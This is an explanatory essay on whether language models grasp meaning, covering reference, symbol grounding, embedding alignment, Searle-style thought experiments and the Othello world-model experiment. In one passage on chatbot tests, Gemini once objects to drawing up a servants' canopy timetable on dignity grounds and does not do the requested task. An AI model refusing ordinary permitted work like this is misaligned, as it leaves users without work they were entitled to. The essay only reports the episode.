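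Even a plain term like "postage stamp" is loosely tied to the objects it names. A stamp could be made of glass, or be bigger than a house, or exist only as an entry in a computer. If intelligent ants had a postal service, their stamps might be smells. We would call all of these stamps because their users pay for them to get letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning comes mostly from its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to other concepts. They compare word meaning to the physics equation f = ma, which most of us find meaningful though we have little idea what force and mass ultimately are.

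A model could learn conceptual roles from text, because people with those concepts wrote it. Similarly, you can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill add that to tell whether a model has the right concepts, you have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, rather than its training data. On their view, O has a good deal of the meaning of "coconut" but not all of it, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before they knew it was H2O.

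This is convincing as an account of what O has learned. If O knows that coconuts are hard, grow on trees and make good ammunition, it would be odd to say that it knows nothing about what "coconut" means. But the examples don't show that a whole language could do without reference. We can think about a tiny accordion because we have come across aphids and accordions, and about glass stamps because we know glass and letters. None of O's English words is tied to things it has come across in this way. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that reference is one part of a concept's role and that some concepts don't need it, though "coconut" probably does.

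### Luke, the ants and Peano

O's words may refer to coconuts regardless of what O knows. Søgaard sorts views about reference in language models partly by whether the proposed source of reference is inside or outside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) look for it outside the model in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*

In one thought experiment, ants at a picnic leave trails in the sand that happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, you get a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

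But Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence in an article. His only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If the name "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. It refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke developed this view in the 1970s. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Yet when someone who can't tell them apart points at an elm and calls it a beech, we take him to have said something false about beeches.

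Suppose a language model reads the same sentence as Luke and repeats the mistake. Its word "Peano" also comes from people whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models get more than form. The forms they get have a history, and this history may be enough for reference even though neither the model nor Luke can inspect it.

The argument contradicts Bender and Koller less directly than it seems to. They say that O can't learn how words relate to things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen say that a model's words may relate to things in that way whether or not the model has learned how. If so, O refers to coconuts when it says "coconut", even though it couldn't find one. Reference of this kind is easy to achieve and is a poor guide to comprehension, since anyone who says that a model understands because its words refer would also have to say that Luke understands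 who Peano was.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, because the link between a word and what it refers to runs through a community of speakers, and it is an open question whether a model belongs to one. A speaker may need to intend, at least implicitly, to use a word as others do. Children seem to have this intention without thinking about it, while ants lack it. To show that isolation from the world isn't the obstacle, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to chat about Peano, most people would say that he was talking about Peano. But Izzy is human, so readers will assume that he has intentions and means what he writes, and it is in doubt whether a model does.

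Other philosophers think this doubt is decisive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also denies that the names a model uses connect to human chains of communication, but holds that the model's sentences can still be true or false because people designed it to produce them.

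Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that a model's text borrows its meaning from the human text it learned from, even when the wording is new. This accounts well for the meaning of a name like "Peano" in a model's text. It is harder to apply when a model invents a name for something nobody has named, since there is no earlier use to borrow from.

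### The stochastic parrot

A year after the octopus paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and others published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a language model normally chooses each token partly at random, favoring likelier ones. In her 2023 lecture, Bender describes a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data, without any reference to meaning. The paper's warning was largely practical. Very large collections of web text are full of prejudice, nobody can check them properly, and readers trust fluent writing even when no one is accountable for it.

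People now use the phrase mostly as a verdict on what models are, and that use combines several claims. Chance does play a part, but a person who tossed a coin to choose between two good answers would still understand both. "Stitching together" suggests scraps of old text, which fits some output but hardly Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems. Whether the system makes any reference to meaning depends on the arguments above, so the label isn't evidence for either side.

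Piantadosi and Hill object that parrots and autocomplete lack the rich internal states that determine what a language model writes. Bender says in the lecture that a model's text isn't grounded in any communicative intent, model of the reader's mind or model of the world. She still illustrated the octopus test with GPT-2's reply about the bear, eight months after OpenAI had released GPT-4. The reply is a fair example of what GPT-2 could do, but a single answer, good or bad, can't show whether a network has a model of the world. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find that out.

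## The reader alone in the National Library of Thailand

*Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* (2023), which Bender presents in her slides as an update of the octopus test, puts the reader in the octopus's place. It asks you to think of a language you don't speak, in a script you can't read. For many people, Thai will do. You are in Thailand's national library with unlimited time and plenty of food, but nobody to talk to. You can use every book except those that contain pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. Could you learn to understand written Thai?

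*Trip to the library* (2025), a blog post that quotes Bender's essay at length, gives suggestions from the many people she has asked, along with her answers. Some would look for an illustrated encyclopedia, or for scientific articles with English terms in English spelling, but she has already removed those. Others would look for a book whose layout shows that it is a translation of one they know well. Bender objects that this brings in outside information. Another suggestion is to list the most frequent strings and guess that they are words like "and" or "the", though this is hard because written Thai doesn't put spaces between words. Bender says that anyone who managed it would be using knowledge that a language model lacks, and would still have little idea what the books were about. You could also use the shelving, since strings unusually common in one section probably have to do with its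 subject. She agrees that this would divide up the vocabulary in an interesting way, but asks how you would find out what any of the words meant.

Bender thinks that with enough patience you would learn what Thai normally looks like, and might even write something a Thai speaker could make sense of, but you still couldn't learn what the books say.

Bender is asking about language models, so she disallows anything that a model trained only on Thai would lack. That is fair, but it leaves you a poor stand-in for the model. You know that libraries sort books by subject and that stories have people in them, and you can hardly help using this knowledge. You also can't keep count of how every string in a library is used, which is what the model does best. One commenter on the blog post noted that a person in the library would have no chance of saying what a sentence meant, whereas a language model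 might well get it right. To explain the sentence in English, though, the model would have to have read English too, which Bender's library rules out. The task feels hopeless partly because no human could do the counting, and to that extent the feeling is not evidence about a machine that can.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar predicament in 1990, in which someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023), each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, never to the things they stand for. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) adds that Harnad meant learning Chinese as a first language. His learner is therefore worse off than Bender's, who has another language to compare with Thai.

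Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself. According to *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he described the meaning that outsiders find in the Chinese room's answers as "parasitic" on their own knowledge of Chinese. Similarly, the words in a book about volcanoes mean something only to its readers.

You can still learn a lot from a dictionary once you know some of its words. If you know "water", "fall" and "cloud", you can look up what rain is. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how large this starting vocabulary has to be. According to the paper, the starting words almost certainly get their meaning from our ability to use our senses to pick out the things they name.

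Harnad built on the Chinese room, but his learner and Bender's have no rulebook. As with the octopus, the question is what they could learn, not whether following rules amounts to understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) points out that Searle's man has no chance of learning Chinese. Harnad was also more hopeful than Searle, and suggested combining symbols with neural networks that learn to categorize sensory input.

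### Matching two vocabularies without a dictionary

The best reply to Bender starts from the counting. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that you can think of as a position in space. Training moves words that occur in similar contexts closer together, because what helps predict the text around "cat" mostly helps with "dog" too. The result is a kind of map of the vocabulary. A computer could make such a map from the Thai library alone, though the map would have no English labels.

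Speakers of different languages talk about many of the same things, so the maps of their languages should look alike. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) reports that researchers noticed this resemblance and guessed that simple operations, such as rotation, would turn one language's map into another's. If so, you could label the Thai map by finding its best fit with an English one.

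Suppose, for example, that you have four English words and score pairs of them from 0 to 100 by how similar their contexts are. You then do the same for four Thai strings, P, Q, R and S. The scores below are invented and run from highest to lowest.

| English pair | Score | Thai pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 80 | Q, S | 77 |
| cat, milk | 40 | P, S | 43 |
| milk, rain | 30 | P, R | 31 |
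| dog, milk | 25 | P, Q | 24 |
| dog, rain | 20 | Q, R | 18 |
| cat, rain | 10 | R, S | 12 |

"Cat" is in both of the top English pairs and S is in both of the top Thai pairs, so S is probably the word for cat. That makes Q "dog" and P "milk", which leaves "rain" for R. As a check, the English and Thai scores in the other four rows agree to within two points. This is the best of the 24 ways to pair the words. The differences between the English and Thai scores add up to 12, compared with 54 for the next best pairing, which swaps "cat" and "dog".

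A real vocabulary has far more possible pairings, but each word also has thousands of scores to fit. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) built bilingual dictionaries this way, without using translated text or comparing spellings. For some language pairs, their method did better than existing methods that had learned from translations. They report that it also worked well for languages as distant as English and Chinese.

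Bender could rightly object that this also brings in outside knowledge, since the match tells you what S means only because you already know what a cat is. But it needs much less outside knowledge than using a familiar book in translation does, because no Thai text has to say the same thing as any English one. So Thai text must contain a good deal of information about what its words stand for, even if a reader needs something else to recover it. Bender's conclusion still holds for a system that has read only Thai.

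### Matching words with pictures

The second map could also come from sight, much as the octopus might match English words with its own experience of the world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that the maps inside image models and language models become more alike as the models improve, because both reflect the same reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of something more real.

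Matching works very well between models that have both learned from text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for translating one model's vectors into another's without any information about which vectors stand for the same passage. In one test, the translated vector was closest to the right passage out of 8,192 candidates 99 per cent of the time.

Matching words to pictures is harder. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) approached the task much like the four-word example, looking for the pairing that made the relations among images agree best with the relations among words. They succeeded on many of their problems and built a simple image classifier without using any labelled images. But they also developed a way to choose sets of items that were likely to match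 well, so their successes don't show that a whole vocabulary would match.

The evidence that the maps are converging also needed correcting. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why bigger models could look more alike than they were. Longer vectors can raise some similarity scores even between unrelated data. And researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a network with more layers has more chances of a lucky one. Gröger and colleagues measured the luck by shuffling the captions, so that each went with the wrong image, and repeating the whole analysis many times. This gave a threshold that chance alone would rarely beat, and they rescaled the real score to match:

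Corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold), or zero if the observed score is below the threshold

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. On a common measure that compares the two maps as wholes, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours have captions that are also among the ten nearest neighbours of its own caption. On this measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that as models improve, they become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

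In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the agreement isn't only local. They joined all the points on each map with the shortest possible set of links, and found that better models also agreed more about which points those links connected. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. The four-word example could still work, because its solution relied on the order of the scores and used the exact numbers only as a check.

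Researchers still disagree about how far the match between words and pictures extends. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement drops as more items are added to the comparison. Models agree well about broad classes but less well about the order of items within a class, and longer captions help only up to a point. The paper describes the result as "two differently organized maps". Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the mismatch comes from the data, so larger models won't remove it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that agreement keeps rising with newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but remains well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. These findings are compatible, since agreement can keep rising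 without becoming complete.

The choice of training text seems to matter as well as the size of the model. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained a small text model on the words that accompanied 940 million web images. This type of model learns by predicting vectors instead of the next token. The small model scored 0.184 for agreement with image models, while a language model 660 times its size scored 0.154. The training method may explain some of the difference, but text written to go with pictures is also an obvious source of information about how things look.

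If a computer in Bender's library had seen the world but had read only Thai, it could probably sort many words into animals, vehicles and food, and might identify the exact meaning of some. Present evidence suggests that it often could not tell which breed of dog a word named.

### What no amount of text can settle

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) looked for a mathematical limit, starting from Bender and Koller's question of whether a learner could work out what programs do from code alone. They gave the learner more help than any real text would. It can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a particular context, and always gets the right answer. From a finite number of such questions, it must build a representation of each expression that would let someone tell which expressions are equal in any context.

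This is always possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, and represents the expression by that string's place in the order. "2+2" and "4" get the same number, because the first string that equals one of them also equals the other.

Learning meaning from text alone can be impossible when the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small programming languages, each with its own number M, which the learner isn't told. Every program checks whether a number n is less than M. In one language M is infinite, so the check always comes out true. Suppose the learner is studying that language and asks about no n larger than 1,000. It would get the same answers if M were 1,001, so it builds the same representations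 for both languages. For any n above 1,000, those representations must be wrong about one of them.

Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. Their standard is also very strict, since a single mistake counts as failure. Even a learner who could run the programs couldn't reliably determine the secret number, because each run reveals the result for only one value of n. The example therefore shows a limit of finite evidence that applies to experimenters as well as readers.

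*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) comes closer to ordinary conversation. It considers what a speaker means on a particular occasion, accepts roughly correct answers, and finds that text leaves out some of the context needed to recover that meaning. For example, someone who writes "Not again!" may be looking at the rain or at a parking ticket, and if the text mentions neither, a reader can't learn which by reading more of it.

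### Does a match amount to reference?

Even a perfect match might not make words refer to anything. You could find four villages whose distances rank their pairs in the same order as the pairs among P, Q, R and S, but nobody would conclude that S names a village. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that structural matches are too easy to find, so something else must determine which match counts.

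They use the term "vector grounding problem" for the version of Harnad's problem that arises for neural networks. In their view, a vector refers to something if it carries information about that thing through a causal chain, and if evolution or learning has given it the function of representing that thing accurately. The chain can run through other people, as it did when Luke picked up the name "Peano" from an article, and it can include a language model.

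The second condition makes it possible to count an output as a mistake. A model trained only to predict text performs its function even when the sentence it correctly predicts is false. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when people rate a model's answers for truthfulness during later training, the model acquires the function of describing the world correctly, so a false answer is a failure. They conclude that some models trained only on text can refer to things.

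One worry is that people reward answers they believe, or that merely sound right, so the model's function may only be to please them. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a system may have the function of giving true answers and perform it badly. Their case is stronger when a computer grades the answers, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand anything. If they are right, they have answered Harnad's question about symbols but not Searle's question about understanding.

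### Putting the pictures back

Training a model on captioned images is like returning the illustrated encyclopedia to the library. The captions show which words go with which pictures, so the model no longer has to match them without examples. Sound recordings can similarly link words like "bark" and "thunder" to sounds. Bender's library excludes such material, so, like the octopus test, it doesn't settle what models trained on images or sound can learn.

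Coelho Mollo and Millière set a stricter standard. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but it would still have only recordings. They also deny that CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to pair images with captions, refers to anything, because its training didn't give it the function of representing the world correctly. This seems too strict, since a model that pairs "a cat" with a photograph of a dog has surely got something wrong about the animal.

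Their clearest example of success is a program that explored a virtual room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a message such as "This is a dax". It then had to pick up the dax on request, and it earned a reward only if it chose the right object.

Models that have both words and pictures don't always connect them well, and they fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. Gideoni and colleagues found fewer of these failures in models whose image and language components had more similar maps to begin with.

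## The stadium and the flashcard sorter, where people compute by hand

Training a model on pictures may connect its words to things, but a person with enough paper could still do all the model's arithmetic without knowing it involved words or pictures. Searle's room is the famous version of this idea. The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Anatoly Dneprov, had published another version 19 years earlier.

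In the short story *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), 1,400 young mathematicians at a congress agree to play a "purely mathematical game" in a stadium. Professor Zarubin seats them in blocks and gives them rules for handling binary numbers. The narrator, for example, has to repeat only the first four digits of each number he hears to the next person. The day is hot and the game is dull, and a student from Saratov slips away before it ends.

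The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them that they translated it into Russian the day before by acting out a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation stored the program, the Ukrainians had the grammar rules and the Russians had the dictionary. The translation was right except for its last word, which came out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort", apparently because the student from Saratov had left.

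The players knew Russian, so any of them would have spotted the mistake if they had seen the word. But they passed it around the stadium as binary digits. Like the woman who repeated a chatbot's words, they understood a language their system used, but their understanding did not affect the output.

Zarubin concludes that "even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking is not the thinking process itself". Golovin, a delegate, objects that each player had acted as a single switch or neuron, and nobody supposes that a single neuron has thoughts. This is the systems reply, made well before Searle answered it. Zarubin responds that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could conceive. Golovin gives up too easily at this point, because Zarubin has only made the idea sound silly.

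Zarubin also claims Turing's support, saying that you have to become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing discussed this view in 1950 but rejected it, because by the same standard you could never know that another person thinks.

Ned Block, who later invented Blockhead, proposed a larger version in 1978, known as the China brain. A billion people with two-way radios do the work of one person's brain for an hour and control an artificial body. Block doubted that such a system would have any conscious experience, even if it winced and screamed at the right moments.

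### A box of cards for every word

The Ural and Schank's programs both followed rules that people had written. In *The Flashcard Sorter* (2025), Johannes Brinz of the University of Osnabrück adapts the story to systems that learn.

You volunteer for a university study, supposedly about how people from different backgrounds sort cards. You receive a stack of flashcards with pictograms on them and two rule books, labelled MODEL and TRAINING. Each day you get a parcel containing several boxes of cards. In the first phase, you take out every box except one. You then follow MODEL to fill a new box with cards from the stack, choosing them based on the cards in the boxes you took out. You compare your box with the one you left in the parcel, then follow TRAINING to change the rules in MODEL. You repeat this with each new parcel.

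In the second phase, you take out all the boxes, fill several new ones and send them back. You no longer have a box to compare yours with. Instead, you get one extra card each morning, and TRAINING tells you how to use it to change MODEL. After this phase, you put TRAINING away and answer each parcel by following MODEL.

| In the story | In a language model |
|---|---|
| A card | One number |
| A box of about 12,000 cards | The vector for one word |
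| A parcel | The prompt, which is the text the model receives |
| The MODEL book | The trained network, with its billions of adjustable numbers |
| The TRAINING book | The training algorithm |
| The box left in the parcel | The word that actually came next |
| The extra card | A person's rating of the model's reply |
| The boxes you send back | The reply |

The extra card could also carry a mark from a computer that checks the answers, as in the later training of many current models.

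After a few months the police ring your doorbell. They tell you that the pictograms are ancient Egyptian numbers, that the boxes stood for words, and that you have been telling terrorists how to build bombs. You protest that you were only shuffling meaningless cards, but they have evidence. Your replies were as good as an expert's. Your boxes for similar words, such as "trigger" and "detonator", contained similar numbers. When "trigger" came up in a sentence about a radio detonator, you changed its box to resemble the one for "detonator" rather than the one for "stimulus". MODEL is full of your handwriting, which proves you were trained. Some of the boxes you trained on encoded pictures of bombs.

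The police back up these points with the work of philosophers and scientists who think that language models grasp some meaning. They cite Piantadosi and Hill for the idea that meaning comes from relations between words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière for the idea that human feedback links a model to the world. But you really did open the door with a clear conscience, and Brinz expects readers to believe you. His argument has two premises:

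1. The flashcard sorter carries out the computation of an advanced language model.
2. The flashcard sorter does not understand the prompts or the replies.
3. So carrying out the computation of an advanced language model is not enough for understanding.

He claims only that Searle's argument works against language models if it works against programs that follow hand-written rules for symbols. He therefore leaves the systems and robot replies aside, and accepts that his version has all the problems of the original. He is answering people who think that Searle's argument became irrelevant when AI changed.

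### Vectors, training and pictures

Some of these people think it matters whether a system computes with vectors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but blamed the kind of computation it used. They thought that the brain transforms vectors, whereas the man in the room follows rules for symbols. Andy Clark similarly thought that Searle was right about Schank's programs but wrong about neural networks. In a 1992 passage that Brinz quotes, Chalmers argued that Searle's argument doesn't apply to neural networks because their syntax and semantics are at different levels. The rules apply to single numbers, while only whole patterns of numbers represent anything.

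The same is true of the flashcards. A single card means nothing and a full box stands for a word, but you don't understand the word. Chalmers would hardly expect you to, because if meaning belongs to patterns across thousands of cards, a person who handles them one at a time is unlikely to notice it. His point about levels is a good one, though it relies on separating the operator from the system, as the systems reply had already done.

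Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues more boldly that vectors already give a model a kind of semantics. Its simplified example places animals on a map by how deadly and how fast they are, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Language models use thousands of dimensions. The article argues that Searle's argument fails because his rulebook contains no such map. But Searle allowed the room any program, so its rulebook could include the map, just as MODEL does, and the man who copied out "8, 3" still wouldn't know that it had to do with snakes. The article reaches a different conclusion because it defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand something. On that definition, the map is good evidence of some understanding.

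Others, including Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke in 2001 and Jumbly Grindrod in 2024, have argued that Searle's argument no longer applies once a system learns instead of following a program. The flashcard sorter goes through training too, but only the book improves, so another volunteer could take over the finished MODEL and do as well as you.

Suppose also that a printing error produced an identical copy of MODEL by luck. Anyone using the copy would carry out the same computation. If there is understanding only when someone uses the trained book, then the computation alone is not enough for understanding, which was Searle's narrow conclusion. If there is understanding in both cases, then training was only a way of finding the right numbers. So appealing to learning can't support the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. People who think a word's history helps to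 fix its meaning can accept this, since they never thought the program was enough.

Brinz's remaining opponents appeal to sensory data. Harnad first suggested that sensory input could ground a system's symbols, though he thinks today's language models are ungrounded. Anand Vaidya argues that training on images can ground a model's words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* treats the success of neural networks at recognising images as empirical evidence against Searle, who had thought that recognising a face at a glance was a specifically biological ability. Neural networks have proved him wrong about that, but his main argument granted the machine perfect performance, so better performance can't refute it. The paper also points out that these networks can run as programs on ordinary digital computers, which are the machines Searle was writing about.

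Some of the sorter's training boxes were for images, sounds and video, but they held numbers like the rest. Like Searle's answer to the robot reply, this shows that the person doing the work learns nothing from the pictures, but not that the boxes fail to refer to detonators. Luke's word "Peano" referred to Peano because of where Luke got it, even though he knew almost nothing about him.

### A room with a dictionary of word transitions

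The flashcard sorter has everything that critics thought was missing from Searle's room. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) changes the room in the opposite direction, by restricting its rules. It takes up a complaint that people who use Searle's argument against language models never specify what "real understanding" is. Searle's rules could cover anything, including the consequences of people's actions, so the paper gives the person in the room only a dictionary of word transitions. The dictionary lists how often each word follows another in a large body of text, with separate entries for different preceding words. For example, "cream" might be likely after "ice" in general, but unlikely if the words before "ice" were "the lake was covered in".

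This person lacks a causal model of the world for predicting what an action will lead to, and a model of other people for working out what they intend. Khamassi and colleagues think language models lack both. Their account of understanding is much easier to investigate than Searle's because it concerns what a system represents and can predict.

In 2023 and early 2024, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were tested with short stories. In one, Uncle Thomas puts a fresh sea bream in his freezer in Paris and flies to Hawaii for two weeks. While he is away, a snowstorm cuts off the city's electricity for a week. When he returns, he wants to cook the fish for friends. Copilot immediately warned that the fish might have thawed and frozen again. Gemini pointed out the problem only after two follow-up questions, and ChatGPT never concluded that this fish had gone bad.

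In another story, a rich family on a picnic asks two servants to take turns holding up a canopy because one of its poles is missing. The chatbots' task was to work out how often the servants should swap places. ChatGPT and Copilot produced timetables. Gemini also produced one on one attempt, but on another it produced an objection that the arrangement was an affront to the servants' dignity.

The fish story is a fair test of whether a system can follow causes and effects, and one of the three chatbots passed it without help. The canopy story tests something else, because you could predict exactly how tired the servants' arms would get and still draw up a timetable. Developers have since replaced these chatbots several times.

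The dictionary is also a doubtful analogy for a language model. Most long strings of words have never occurred before, so the dictionary would have no entries for them, and one that covered them all would be as impossible as Blockhead's tape. A language model has to give probabilities for these new strings too, and one way to do that well is to represent what the text describes. Learning from word statistics doesn't show that a model contains only word statistics. The thought experiment assumes that the person in the room has no causal model, but researchers have to find out whether a trained network has one.

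### Why the sorter is the wrong suspect

The police in Brinz's story have good evidence, but nearly all of it is about how the numbers in the boxes relate to one another and how the rules in MODEL change them, not about you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Searle inside a robot. If the robot smashed up Tokyo while he followed his notebooks without knowing what it was doing, he wouldn't be guilty, because he wouldn't be the agent. Likewise, your innocence shows that you didn't know what the replies meant. The police should probably look for whoever sent the parcels, but your innocence leaves open whether anything else understood the replies.

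So the flashcard argument has the same gap as Searle's. McCarthy, quoted in Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, accused Searle of confusing the mental qualities of one process with those of another that the first is interpreting. Copeland said that the fallacy of moving from part to whole was "even more glaring" with a gymnasium of people simulating a brain than with one man in a room. That would apply to Dneprov's stadium as well. Searle and the flashcard sorter are each the only person in the story, so readers naturally look for the understanding in them, but it is harder to know where to look among the stadium's 1,400 people.

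The philosopher David Cole tried to produce the opposite intuition. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of being doused in chemicals and squirting them at its neighbours. The neurons would find it implausible that together they understood English, even though they did.

We can also ask what the sorter's ignorance would tell us if we had no idea whether the computation understood anything. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second:

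Odds that the computation understands, after learning that the sorter is ignorant = odds beforehand × (chance of ignorance if the computation understands ÷ chance of ignorance if it doesn't)

You will almost certainly not know what the replies mean, whether or not the computation understands them, because nothing in your instructions tells you that a box stands for a word. Your ignorance therefore barely changes the odds that the computation understands. You could reach a different answer only if you expected, as Penrose does, that any understanding produced by your own work would affect your own awareness.

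None of this gives a reason to think that the stadium or the flashcards understand anything. Block argued that we have good reason to treat brains and crowds differently. A lump of grey matter seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd with radios, but each of us knows from our own case that brains can have them, and we have no such knowledge about the crowd. The crowd's screams can also be explained by the fact that its designers built it to mimic us.

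This argument is strong for pain, and it also applies to language models, which learn by imitating what people write. It is weaker for understanding, if that means applying a concept to new cases, because that is much harder to fake than pain.

### One reply worked out with pencil and paper

The sorter answers a parcel a day. To see how long a reply would really take, consider the model with 8 billion parameters that Morris and colleagues used as an example. For each token it reads or writes, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Suppose the question and the reply come to 120 tokens, and that you need only ten seconds for each multiplication and addition together, which is quick for numbers with several digits:

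8 billion parameters × 120 tokens × 10 seconds = 9.6 trillion seconds, or about 300,000 years

You would have to work without sleep. A model with a trillion parameters would take 125 times as long if it used all of them for every token, though many large models use only some. Training the smaller model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, so training it by hand on 15 trillion tokens of text would take you more than 100 million billion years, millions of times the age of the universe.

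More people would produce the reply faster. If they could divide the work perfectly and pass on results instantly, the 1,400 mathematicians in the stadium would need about 220 years, and Block's billion people would need two hours and 40 minutes.

Block's own scheme was much less efficient, because he gave each person one line of a table that says what to do for a particular combination of internal state and input. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports that the Churchlands thought an adequate version would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. No one can comprehend a crowd that size, so intuitions about what it could feel are weak evidence. The arithmetic of a neural network is much easier to divide among people, since each person can do some of the multiplications.

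Block didn't think that speed should matter. He imagined intelligent creatures so slow that we could see them conversing only in time-lapse films, while they could make sense of us only by watching films of us slowed down. It would be odd to say that they didn't understand one another just because they were slow. A reply that arrives after 300,000 years is useless to the person who asked, but the delay is a flaw in performance and doesn't show a lack of understanding.

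The sorter would spend about 2,500 years on each token, which matters to how much we should trust the story. At that pace he could hardly be expected to notice that the token was part of a sentence about detonators, yet it is natural to picture him getting through a pile of cards in an afternoon and still failing to see the point of them.

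## The crow that called out legal Othello moves

The flashcard sorter handles every number in the model but learns nothing about what the numbers do. Another thought experiment leaves out the operator and looks at the system's own working notes. Kenneth Li, a computer scientist at Harvard, described it in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, a 2023 article in The Gradient about an experiment he had helped to run. He credited the thought experiment to his colleague Martin Wattenberg.

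You and a friend often play the board game Othello, speaking only to call out each move. A crow outside an open window can hear you but can't see the board. After many visits it starts to call out moves of its own, and they are almost always legal. It may have picked up superficial patterns, such as which openings are common, or it may somehow be keeping track of the game.

Then, while cleaning the windowsill, you find two kinds of birdseed laid out in a grid that matches the last position you played. During the next game, you watch the crow nudge a seed into place after a move and look over the grid before it calls. Your friend distracts the crow and rearranges some of the seeds. The crow looks back at the grid and calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

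Li concludes that the crow has formed a model of the game, which people can read and use to steer what the crow does. He adds that the crow may not know what makes a move good, what it is to play a game, or that you once played badly on purpose to cheer up your friend. He declines to say whether the crow understands what it hears.

Unlike most thought experiments about competence without comprehension, this one encourages its audience to say that the system understands. It does so partly through details that shouldn't matter, such as the crow being a clever animal that cocks its head. If a machine dropped and scanned the seeds instead, they would explain the legal moves just as well, but fewer people would feel that the machine understood anything. Searle could also have put the seeds in his room, where the man would move them by rule without knowing that they recorded a game.

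### Why the crow needs a board

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and the trapped discs change colour.

At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens with E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5, so it turns black. The middle of the board now looks like this:

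| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | – | – | – | – |
| **3** | – | – | Black | – |
| **4** | – | Black | Black | – |
| **5** | – | White | Black | – |
| **6** | – | – | – | – |

White has three legal replies, and each traps one black disc against the white disc on D5. D3 traps the disc on D4, F5 traps the one on E5, and F3 traps the one on E4 diagonally.

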